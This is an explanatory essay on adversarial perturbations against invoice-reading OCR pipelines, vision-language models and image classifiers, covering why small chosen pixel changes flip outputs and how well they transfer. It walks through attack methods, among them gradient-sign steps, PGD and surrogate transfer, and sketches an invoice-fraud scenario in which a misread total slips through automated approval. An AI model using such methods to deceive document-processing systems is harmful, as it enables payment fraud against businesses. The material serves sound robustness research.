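# Adversarial perturbations against document-processing and classification models: why they work and how often they transfer

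## How software reads a document, and what an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output while a person still reads the input the same way. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists 2004 work on simple spam filters among the early cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks, and the problem remains unsolved.

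Companies now use neural networks to read invoices, receipts, cheques and forms, and to sort records into categories. An attacker's ideal perturbation of an invoice would make the software record a total of 7,250.00 while every human reader still saw 1,250.00. How close anyone has come to that depends on how the software processes the page before storing the result in a database.

### From page image to payment

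When a supplier emails a scanned invoice to a customer, the customer's software reads the page as a grid of numbers. A greyscale image of 1,024 by 768 pixels holds 786,432 numbers, each a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The software usually resizes this grid to the dimensions the next model expects, and some systems also convert it to black and white by comparing every pixel with a threshold. Both steps discard information, and a perturbation that they remove has no effect.

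Optical character recognition (OCR) then turns the image of text into characters and records each word's bounding box, the rectangle it occupies on the page. Microsoft's *Document Intelligence invoice model*, the documentation of a commercial invoice reader, lists phone photos, scans and digital PDFs as possible inputs. Text must be at least 12 pixels high in an image of the size above, or about 8-point type at 150 dots per inch. The output has separate parts for all recognised text (by page, line and word), tables and their bounding boxes, and named fields such as customer, invoice number and total.

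A layout model assigns the words to named fields. It takes the words and their positions, often with the page image, and learns from labelled examples that the number to the right of "Total due" is probably the amount owed. Nguyen Tien and Le (2025) explain in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* that companies keep this chain of separate steps because an auditor can trace an amount back to its box on the page.

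Microsoft's *Invoice processing prebuilt AI model* gives the extracted total as text and as a number, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. An attacker might also care about other fields. The invoice model from UiPath, another software vendor, extracts 27 fields, including the bank account number and IBAN. Accounting software then derives more fields from the extracted ones, and Microsoft lists the vendor account, invoice type, procurement category and currency among them.

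Microsoft's *Automated vendor invoicing processes overview* describes a "touchless" process in which an imported invoice is approved and entered in the accounts without manual intervention. The software can match the invoice against records of goods received, and it posts the invoice only if the imported total equals the total it calculates from the invoice data. If the software misread the total but read the line items correctly, the invoice would fail this check and go to a clerk. Administrators can choose whether clerks review all invoices, only those with errors or warnings, or only those with errors. They also set the confidence score below which a warning appears, according to Microsoft's *Invoice capture solution configuration groups*. A misreading that is consistent across fields and has a high confidence score can therefore reach the accounts without a person checking it, at least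 where no purchase order or delivery record contradicts it.

Documents attract interest as targets largely because the sender makes the file and the output may move money. Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) add in *Counterfeit Answers* that encryption and integrity checks do not stop such attacks, because they only show that nobody altered the file after the sender finished it. The paper also points to the Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI agents start payments themselves.

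There is much less evidence that criminals use optimised perturbations. NIST describes a case study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing perturbations. This is only one detector in a different field, but it is a reason to treat the laboratory results on documents as evidence that such attacks are possible, not that they are common.

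### One model instead of a chain

An OCR-free model skips the separate steps and answers a question, such as "What is the total?", directly from the page image. Pintore and colleagues studied two small OCR-free models, Pix2Struct and Donut. Pix2Struct prints the question as a header on top of the page image, whereas Donut takes it as text. Large vision-language models, which accept images and text and produce text, can also answer questions about a page, among many other tasks.

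Such a model doesn't have to produce an intermediate list of words and boxes that an auditor or a second program could inspect. In the chain, though, later steps inherit the mistakes of earlier ones. Han, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, saw this in MinerU2.5, a parser that first divides the page into regions and then reads each region. Wrong decisions about regions led to badly wrong output even where the text itself was clean.

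### What the model computes

A classifier turns a list of numbers into one of a fixed set of categories. Write the page as a vector *x* with one entry per pixel. From *x* the model computes a logit *z* for every category, a raw score on no particular scale. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software then picks the category with the highest probability. Suppose the logits for "office supplies", "travel" and "consulting" are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The probabilities are then 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the software files the invoice under office supplies. If a change to the pixels moves the first two logits to 1.4 and 1.6, the probabilities become 0.40, 0.49 and 0.11, and the software files the invoice under travel. The calculation includes no separate check of whether the page looks like a travel invoice.

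A model that generates text makes this choice repeatedly, and its categories are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. At each step it computes a logit for every token. The models in Pintore and colleagues' tests then choose the token with the highest probability and append it to the answer. Each choice depends on the page and on the tokens already chosen. An amount like 1,250.00 may take several tokens, so an attacker who wants a specific different amount has to control several choices in a row, whereas changing one is enough to make the answer wrong.

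Two more quantities explain how anyone finds a useful change. The loss measures how badly the model does on an input whose correct answer is *y*:

$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y$$

In the example the loss for "office supplies" is 0.42 before the change and 0.91 after it. For generated text the loss is the sum over all tokens of the correct answer. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each pixel:

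$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_n}\right)$$

Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Developers do the same calculation during training, but for the model's internal weights, which they adjust to lower the loss. An attacker uses the rates for the pixels to decide how to change the page, without changing the weights.

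### How large a change may be

Write the perturbed page as *x* + *δ*, where *δ* lists the change to each pixel. A perturbation budget *ε* caps the size of *δ*, and researchers measure that size in three main ways:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{(largest change to any pixel)}$$

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{(overall size)}$$

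$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\} \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{(number of changed pixels)}$$

Which of two changes is bigger can depend on the measure. Shifting every pixel of the 1,024 by 768 page by 8 levels gives an L-infinity size of 8, an L2 size of about 7,094 and an L0 count of 786,432. Turning a hundred white pixels black gives 255, 2,550 and 100. The first change is larger by L2 and L0 but smaller by L-infinity. In a purely black-and-white image, a pixel can only flip, so the natural measure is the number of flipped pixels.

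These numbers don't measure whether a person still reads the page correctly, which the definition requires. Pintore and colleagues allow changes of 8 or 32 levels across the whole page, but 96 levels inside a small patch in the corner. The patch is visible, so the attack relies on readers taking it for a stamp or a logo. Han and colleagues put their changes inside the strokes of a visible watermark and tested readability directly. Fifteen volunteers judged all of the original text readable in about 98% of their ratings of the attacked pages, against 99% for clean pages, so the watermark still meets the definition of an adversarial perturbation.

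In an OCR-based chain, a perturbation can change the bounding boxes and the recognised text as well as the pixels. Nguyen Tien and Le set a separate limit for each. A moved box must keep a minimum overlap with the original, and at most a tenth of the characters can change. These limits work well for stress-testing the layout model, but the customer's system produces the boxes and recognised text, so an outside sender can influence them only through the page.

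### Forgery, scan noise and hidden text

In an ordinary forgery, someone edits the amount on the page, and software and human readers both read the new amount. Scan noise, such as blur, shadow or compression damage, can cause misreadings, but nobody adds it to cause errors.

Hidden text is easier to confuse with an adversarial perturbation, because both leave the page looking normal to a person. In *MALDOC*, Shekhar, Bordoloi and colleagues add invisible text to PDF files or remap their fonts, so that software extracting the text layer gets different words from those on the screen. These attacks exploit the file format, whereas an adversarial perturbation changes the visible image. Their threat model excludes documents that exist only as scans.

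### What the attacker wants and knows

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a specific wrong output, such as a particular amount, while in an untargeted attack any wrong output will do. The difference matters a lot to a fraudster because a clerk will most likely review a garbled total, but a plausible one may get paid.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Pintore and colleagues assume this kind of access and also assume that the attacker knows the question the model will be given. The second assumption can be realistic, since an automated system may use the same question for every invoice. They present their results as an upper bound on what an attacker can do. Han and colleagues' attack doesn't require knowing the question, but it does require the weights of the part of the model that processes the image.

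One way to attack a model without access to its weights, known as a black-box attack, is to query it many times and watch how the output changes. NIST reports that recent query attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries if the attacker can see at least the predicted category. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, consider a harder case, where the attacker submits an image and gets back only the transcribed text. A supplier who emails an invoice sees even less, perhaps only whether the payment arrives, and sending a few hundred trial invoices would attract attention.

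The other method needs no feedback. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, whose weights he has, and sends the result to the attacked model in the hope that it works there too. Sun and colleagues call this method unreliable for a model as specialised as a document parser, but testing that claim requires measuring how often perturbations transfer.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker reaches the goal, and published rates depend heavily on how success is defined. For targeted attacks, Pintore and colleagues require an exact match with the attacker's chosen answer. For untargeted attacks, they count any answer that differs from the correct one, even by a single character. Their formula doesn't exclude answers that were already wrong before the attack, and on clean invoices the two models scored only 51% and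 41% on a scale that gives credit for near matches. Some of the untargeted "successes" may therefore be errors the models would have made anyway.

Han and colleagues avoid this by counting only questions that the model answered correctly on the clean page. In their controls, an ordinary watermark of the same shape turned 4% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, wrong, and random noise of about the same strength inside the strokes did so for 5%. Only an attack's effect beyond such figures comes from the optimisation.

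For whole pages of text, Sun and colleagues use a similarity ratio between the transcriptions before and after the attack:

$$\rho = \frac{2M}{|a| + |b|}$$

Here *M* is the number of characters in matching blocks, and the denominator is the combined length of the two texts. They call an untargeted attack successful when *ρ* is 0.05 or less, which means almost nothing of the original transcription is left. If an attack changes 1,250.00 to 7,250.00, seven of the eight characters still match, so *ρ* is 0.875 for the amount alone and very nearly 1 for a full page. That attack would not count as successful, even though the error could cost money.

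The transfer rate is the share of perturbations computed on a surrogate that also fool the attacked model. Suppose an attacker makes 100 perturbations, 80 of them fool the surrogate, and 20 of those 80 also fool the attacked model. The transfer rate is 20% of all attempts or 25% of those that worked on the surrogate, and papers can report either figure. The rate also depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wanted the model to return 7,250.00 and it misreads the amount as 1,258.00, the perturbation has transferred as an untargeted attack but failed as a targeted one.

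## Why many tiny changes add up in a high-dimensional input

One of the two groups that published the effect in 2013 found it by asking how little an image has to change before a network puts it in a different category. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote the question as an optimisation problem. Given an image *x* and a wrong category *l*, find the smallest change *r* that makes the classifier *f* choose *l*, while every pixel keeps a valid brightness between 0 and 1:

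$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

Solving this exactly is hard in general, so they approximated the answer. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see but made the network choose the wrong category.

Random noise did far less damage than deliberately chosen changes in tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. One small network got every training digit wrong after chosen changes that averaged 0.058 per pixel, or about 15 brightness levels out of 255. Random noise of nearly twice that strength caused no errors in the same network. Even noise that made the digits barely legible left about half of them correctly classified.

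Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the harmful images sit in tiny pockets, so rare that random sampling would never hit one, yet spread so that almost every image would have one nearby, much as every real number has a rational number nearby. This doesn't fit well with their own finding that a linear classifier failed at almost the same size of change, 0.062, because the boundaries between its categories are flat and leave no room for pockets.

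### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause, which starts from that linear classifier. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. If no pixel may change by more than *ε*, then

$$s(x + \delta) - s(x) = \sum_i w_i \delta_i \le \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

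Each term in the first sum is at most $\varepsilon |w_i|$. It reaches that value when the pixel gets brighter by the full *ε* if its weight is positive, or darker by *ε* if its weight is negative. The attacker can do this for all pixels at once, so the largest possible shift is *ε* times the sum of the absolute weights. Reversing every change lowers the score by the same amount.

Suppose a linear model gives each pixel in a 10,000-pixel image a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and each pixel can change by up to 2 levels out of 255, so *ε* is about 0.0078. Changing one pixel by that amount shifts the score by a negligible 0.000078, but changing all 10,000 so that they push the score in the same direction shifts it by 0.78.

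If every pixel changes by the same 2 levels but the signs are random, most of the effects on the score cancel. A sum of 10,000 random plus and minus ones is typically about 100 in size, the square root of 10,000, so the score shifts by only about 0.008. Choosing the signs so that every change moves the score in the same direction shifts it about 100 times as far, without altering any pixel more.

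In the earlier invoice example, the logit for "office supplies" was 1.0 higher than the logit for "travel". If *s* is the gap between those two logits, changing each pixel by 3 levels in a chosen direction is enough to reverse the decision. Random noise would have to change every pixel by all 255 levels to have a typical effect of that size.

Deep networks are not linear, but developers build them largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For a small change, the gradient of the loss can therefore stand in for the weights:

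$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by changing every pixel by *ε* in the direction of the gradient's sign, in one step. The error rate of a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network misread 89.4% of the changed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The changes were large, about 64 intensity levels per pixel, though people still read such digits easily because the originals are almost pure black and white. In their example for GoogLeNet, a classifier of colour photographs, a change of about one level per pixel was enough to cause a misclassification.

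The success of a single straight step suggests that adversarial inputs occupy broad regions rather than tiny pockets. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied the length of the step on one digit, the logits changed almost linearly, and the wrong answers covered a wide, unbroken range of step lengths. Training a network on digits with random noise barely helped, because random noise rarely points in a harmful direction. The network still misread 86% to 90% of the adversarially altered digits.

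They also tried a less linear design, a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near a learned centre. It misread 55.4% of the changed digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. Such networks generalise poorly, so they are not a practical replacement, but the result supports the idea that near-linear behaviour produces the *confident* errors.

### The white-page limit

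The calculation so far assumes every pixel can get brighter or darker. On a clean white page, the background pixels are already at 255 and can't get brighter. If positive and negative weights are equally common, about half of the useful changes are unavailable, and the shift in the worked example falls from 0.78 to 0.39.

Random noise also loses half its effect, so the chosen change is still about 100 times as effective. An attacker could make up the loss by darkening the other 5,000 pixels by 4 levels instead of 2. This would again shift the score by 0.78, but it would raise the overall (L2) size of the change from 200 to 283 levels. Solid black ink has the opposite limit because it can only get lighter.

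Half is a rough figure, because a trained model's weights may not split evenly over the background and photographed paper is rarely pure white. Paper at a brightness of 240 can still be brightened by 15 levels, which is more than a budget of 2 or 8 requires.

Visibility may be a bigger problem for the attacker. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of an ox in which the perturbation visibly distorts the smooth sky, while changes confined to a small set of pixels can hide in the grass. A blank margin is more like the sky, so changes there would probably be easier to see.

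If the software converts the page to black and white first, the attacker has to flip whole pixels. In the worked example, each flip shifts the score by 0.01, so closing a gap of 1.0 takes 100 flips, or 1% of the image.

### Larger images have larger gradients

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the shift to grow in proportion to the number of pixels. That would be right if the weights stayed the same size, but they don't, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out. Developers start training from random weights and make them smaller when a unit has more inputs, so that signals neither explode nor fade on their way through the network. With *n* inputs a typical weight is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which for 10,000 pixels is the 0.01 of the worked example. The largest shift is then

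$$\varepsilon \cdot n \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = \varepsilon \sqrt{n}$$

For a single linear unit and a budget of 2 levels, this gives:

| Pixels | Typical weight | Shift with chosen signs | Typical shift with random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | 0.036 | 0.22 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.78 | 0.008 |
| 40,000 | 0.005 | 1.57 | 0.008 |
| 786,432 (a page of 1,024 by 768) | 0.0011 | 6.96 | 0.008 |

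An adversarially chosen change has a stronger effect as resolution increases, while random noise remains equally harmless. Testing an invoice reader only on noisy scans would therefore reveal very little about its vulnerability to adversarial changes.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the square-root growth holds at the start of training for fully connected ReLU networks and for convolutional ones, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Training changes the weights, so they also tested trained networks. They enlarged small colour photographs from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks of similar structure on each size. The sum of the absolute gradients still grew with the square root of the number of inputs, and the networks became easier to fool.

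Copying pixels adds no information, and accuracy on clean images was the same at every size, so the added weakness came from the networks rather than the photographs. Adversarial training (training on perturbed images with their correct labels) reduced the growth in weakness with image size and eventually removed it. Accuracy began to fall around when that growth was nearly gone.

The proof doesn't cover networks with residual connections, which carry a signal past a layer and are standard in the transformer models that now read documents. For untrained networks, however, a 2025 paper supports the same conclusion. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* proves that small harmful changes exist for convolutional ReLU networks with random weights, at any constant depth and any width. An earlier proof by Daniely and Shacham covered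 only fully connected networks in which every layer is narrower than the one before. A network can therefore be vulnerable before training, but neither proof establishes how much of that vulnerability remains afterward.

### Concentration of measure

Another group of arguments is based on the space of possible images rather than the model's weights. In high dimensions, almost all points on a sphere lie close to any given equator, an effect known as concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a single coordinate of a point is typically about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045, in size.

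Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used this to tie the distance to the nearest error to the error rate. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the points on such a sphere wrong. The arrangement that keeps errors farthest from everything else is a cap around one pole. But so few points lie near the pole that a cap holding 1% of them has to extend down to a height of 0.10 above the equator, where most points are. In general, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

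$$d(E) \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1 - \mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *μ* is the error rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Four times as many dimensions halve the distance.

"Adversarial Spheres" describes a toy task in 500 dimensions, in which a network must tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that stayed on the sphere still found misclassified points, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

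A similar result holds for normally distributed data. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that, among all error regions of a given probability, the region on one side of a flat boundary has the fewest points within a given distance of it. A flat boundary is therefore the best case for that error rate.

Images don't lie on a sphere, so Shafahi and colleagues worked with the cube of all possible images, in which each pixel takes any value from 0 to 1. They consider a category to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from this category is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance *ε* of an image that gets a different label, with probability at least

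$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Here *U* is the highest density of the category's images, which is 1 if they fill the cube evenly and larger if they cluster. For *U* = 1 and *ε* = 1, the probability is 99.97%. Spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, an L2 distance of 1 changes each pixel by only about 2.6 levels.

### Whether the weakness is inevitable

The 99.97% figure applies to images that look like television static. Suppose instead that each pixel of an invoice can take only half of the brightness range. The invoices then fill at most one part in 2<sup>10,000</sup> of the cube, so *U* is at least 2<sup>10,000</sup>, and the formula guarantees nothing until *ε* reaches about 33, equivalent to changing every pixel by 85 levels. Real pages have long runs of identical white pixels, so they cluster far more tightly than this. The theorem also assumes that the classifier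 labels every possible image, with no "don't know" option. It guarantees very little, even for evenly spread images, when the limit is on the change to each pixel, as in the worked example.

Shafahi and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from MNIST. Enlarging the digits by copying pixels made ordinary classifiers easier to fool, but the researchers proved that the limit on how robust the best possible classifier can be stays the same relative to the size of the image. Small colour photographs were much easier to attack than digits enlarged to nearly the same number of inputs, even after adversarial training. They attribute this mainly to the variety of the photographs. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed because the answer depends on the data and on how one measures a change. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues go further and argue that real images break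 the geometric assumptions, so the vulnerability more likely comes from the classifiers.

The sphere result also applies only to classifiers that make some errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with a structure better suited to the task, and with unlimited training data it separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust classifier for the same spheres.

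For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was 1.3. Geometry would thus allow errors to be about five times as far away at a similar error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

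People are the obvious counterexample. Someone who can't tell two pages apart can't consistently read different amounts from them, so people resist at least the changes too faint to see. They also cope with many visible ones, including the digits changed by 64 levels and the attacked watermarks that Han and colleagues' volunteers could read through. But all of these changes targeted networks. Nobody can compute the gradient of a human reader, so we don't know how well people would resist visible changes optimised to fool them.

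For black-and-white images there are also mathematical counterexamples. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, proved that some linear classifiers withstand a large number of pixel flips. In their first theorem, each of *m* categories gets a random pattern of black and white pixels as its weights. An image's score for a category is the number of pixels that agree with the pattern minus the number that disagree. Two random patterns agree on about half of their pixels, so an image identical to one pattern scores *n* for its own category and close to 0 for the others. Each flip closes the gap by at most 4, and the image therefore withstands

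$$\frac{n}{4} - \frac{\sqrt{2n \ln m}}{2}$$

flips. With 10,000 pixels and ten categories, that is about 2,390. The guarantee covers only one image per category, though, and that image is itself random static.

Their second theorem is about random images. The classifier only checks whether more than half of the pixels are white, and a random image with $n$ pixels withstands at least $\sqrt{n}/8$ flips on average, or 12.5 for an image of 10,000 pixels. No classifier could do enormously better on such images. Shafahi and colleagues have a companion theorem for a limit on the number of changed pixels, and by its formula 200 changes are enough to cause a misclassification in at least 96% of uniformly distributed images of this size. The two results are not exact counterparts, because their pixels can take any brightness, but in both the number of changes grows with the square root of the number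 of pixels.

The theorems of Balkanski and colleagues show that a few flips aren't guaranteed to fool every classifier on every image, and that a linear classifier with many inputs can be robust on at least some images. They don't show that training produces such a classifier, or that a robust one could read an invoice. Counting white pixels, for example, isn't enough to read one. In the same paper's experiments, flipping at most 7 of 784 pixels fooled a trained convolutional network on 80% of the digits, whereas the first theorem's construction withstands about 165 flips at that size.

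Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished what a network can represent from what training finds. A network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate a function that resists small changes to its input, but ordinary training optimizes only for correct answers on the training examples. Many different classifiers can give those answers, so which one a company ends up with depends partly on the patterns in its data.

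## Why models rely on patterns that people do not see

A scanned page contains many clues to its category that a person would not use. RVL-CDIP, the standard test collection for document classification, holds 400,000 pages in 16 categories such as invoice, letter and memo. The pages come from an archive of documents from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and most bear a litigation ID code. Tobacco3482 is a smaller collection from the same archive. *Spurious Cues in RVL-CDIP and Tobacco3482 Document Classification* (Larson, Duwal and colleagues, 2025) examines these ID codes as spurious cues, which are patterns that predict the label in one collection but are unrelated to the task.

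Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, extended earlier work and found numeric codes on 92% of the RVL-CDIP pages. A classifier given only features of the codes chose the right category 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. A leading model lost 11.0 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers removed the codes. *Label Errors in the Tobacco3482 Dataset* (2024) had already cited a warning from Saifullah and colleagues that numeric codes affect results on both RVL-CDIP and Tobacco3482.

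An invoice from an ordinary supplier has no such code, so whatever a model learned from the codes is useless there. Image-only models trained on RVL-CDIP lost up to 28 points on documents from other sources, while text models lost 3 to 4. The codes probably explain only part of the drop, since the archive covers a single industry and ends in 2006.

Larson and Leach's result shows that document classifiers pick up whatever predicts the label, which may include patterns too faint for anyone to see. It doesn't show that a faint change would fool these models, because Larson and Leach removed ID codes, which people can see even if they ignore them, rather than computing perturbations.

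### Robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that standard attacks often work by reversing such faint patterns. On this account, a perturbation that makes a model classify a letter as an invoice adds patterns found in real invoices, at a strength people don't notice.

Their definitions cover a task with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

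$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\, f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on unchanged images but can stop being useful after a small perturbation. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, the large black word "INVOICE" at the top of a page would be robust because the letters stay almost black, but a slight difference in the grain of the paper would not be. Ordinary training minimises the loss on unchanged images, so it does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features.

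### Ten thousand faint features

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict in a simple statistical model. Suppose an input has 10,000 features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

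If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label (6% of its normal variation), the mean of the average moves from 0.03 to −0.03 and accuracy drops to 0.1%. Under the definitions, the scaled average's usefulness falls from 0.95 to −0.95. The small shifts add up, as in any linear model. Equal weights are already the best choice for these features, so better training on the same objective wouldn't remove the weakness.

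The conflict appears when the input also has one feature that people can see. Suppose this feature is always +1 or −1 and equals the label 90% of the time. A shift of 0.06 can't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 90% of the time, with or without an attack.

Any other classifier with 99% accuracy would also fail under this attack. The attack makes the faint features of a +1 input look just like those of an ordinary −1 input, while the visible feature is still +1 in 90% of the attacked inputs. The same combination occurs in 10% of ordinary −1 inputs, so a classifier with a 1% error rate can mislabel at most a tenth of those. It must label the rest −1, and because it can't tell the attacked inputs with this combination apart from the ordinary ones, it labels at least nine-tenths of them −1 too. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 9%.

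*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that such shifted inputs are not proper adversarial examples. The objection is understandable, because the attacker has changed nearly all of the evidence. For a typical attacked input, a statistician who knew the whole model would put the odds at about 7 million to 1 in favor of the wrong label, even after counting the visible feature, which favors the correct one. But the attack still counts if the standard is what a person reads on the page, because the person sees only the visible feature.

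### The relabelling experiment

Real images don't come with a list of their faint features, so Ilyas and colleagues tested for them indirectly. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the photographs.
2. For every training image they picked a target category, either at random or by a fixed rule that always took the next category on the list. Under the fixed rule, every dog gets the target "frog".
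3. They perturbed the image until the classifier chose the target. They used 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient while staying within the budget. The budget was an L2 size of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 2 levels out of 255 if spread evenly.
4. They replaced the true label with the target, so that a person would see a photograph of a dog labelled "frog".
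5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine groups of animals.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random category and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
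| Perturbed towards the next category and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the experiment in the last row, every training image labelled "frog" visibly showed a dog, so a classifier that had learned from the visible content would call ordinary dogs frogs. The new CIFAR-10 classifier gave the true label for 43.7% of the test photographs and the next category on the list for only 16.2%. The faint changes to the training images must have contained something that also occurs in real photographs of frogs.

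As a control, the researchers made the perturbations with an adversarially trained classifier, which should rely much less on faint patterns. The new classifier then relied on the visible content, giving the next category for 65.5% of the photographs and the true label for 5.8%.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the faint patterns instead. For every training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it had to the training image. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted images had 85.4% accuracy on unchanged photographs and 48.2% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. One trained the same way on the original photographs had 95.3% and 4.5%. The training data clearly affect robustness, but this method isn't a shortcut to a robust model, because making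 the adjusted images requires one already.

### Replies and counterexamples

Visible features may explain some of the accuracy in the random-category version. A perturbation towards "frog" might slightly strengthen visible frog features, and a new model could learn from that over thousands of images. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear model on provably robust features alone and got 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. The same method got 6.8% with the fixed rule, where the visible content points to the wrong label, so that version showed no sign of leakage.

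Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that this kind of result doesn't require perturbations. He trained a model on unmodified images that were all mislabeled, and it still did better than chance on the original test set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) suggest how this could happen in their reply in *Discussion and Author Responses*. If a mediocre model labels a horse "frog" because of the green background, a new model can learn from this mistake that green goes with frogs, which is often true. They see the same process in their own experiment. Still, Wallace's result means that surprisingly good accuracy from wrong labels isn't, on its own, evidence of invisible features.

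*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives the most direct counterexample. Nakkiran computed perturbations that pushed one network towards the target category while keeping ten other networks, trained on the same task, at the true label. This should cancel any pattern that the networks share. The perturbations fooled the first network almost every time. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with them, under a limit of 8 levels per pixel. The new classifier gave the true label for only 2.5% of the test images and the next category, which training had paired with the visible content, for 75.9%. These perturbations exploited quirks of one network and contained nothing useful about the target. They also rarely fooled newly trained networks, which fits the idea that shared features help perturbations transfer.

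He also repeated the original version, using ordinary PGD and the same limit. The new classifier gave the true label for 23.7% of the images and the next category for 40.4%. Whether a classifier relies more on faint patterns than on visible ones in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment thus seems to depend on the details of the attack and the network.

Nakkiran also built a task in which every image is either nearly all black or nearly all white. A simple linear classifier can solve it and withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. He gave 10% of the 10,000 training images the wrong label and trained a network until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

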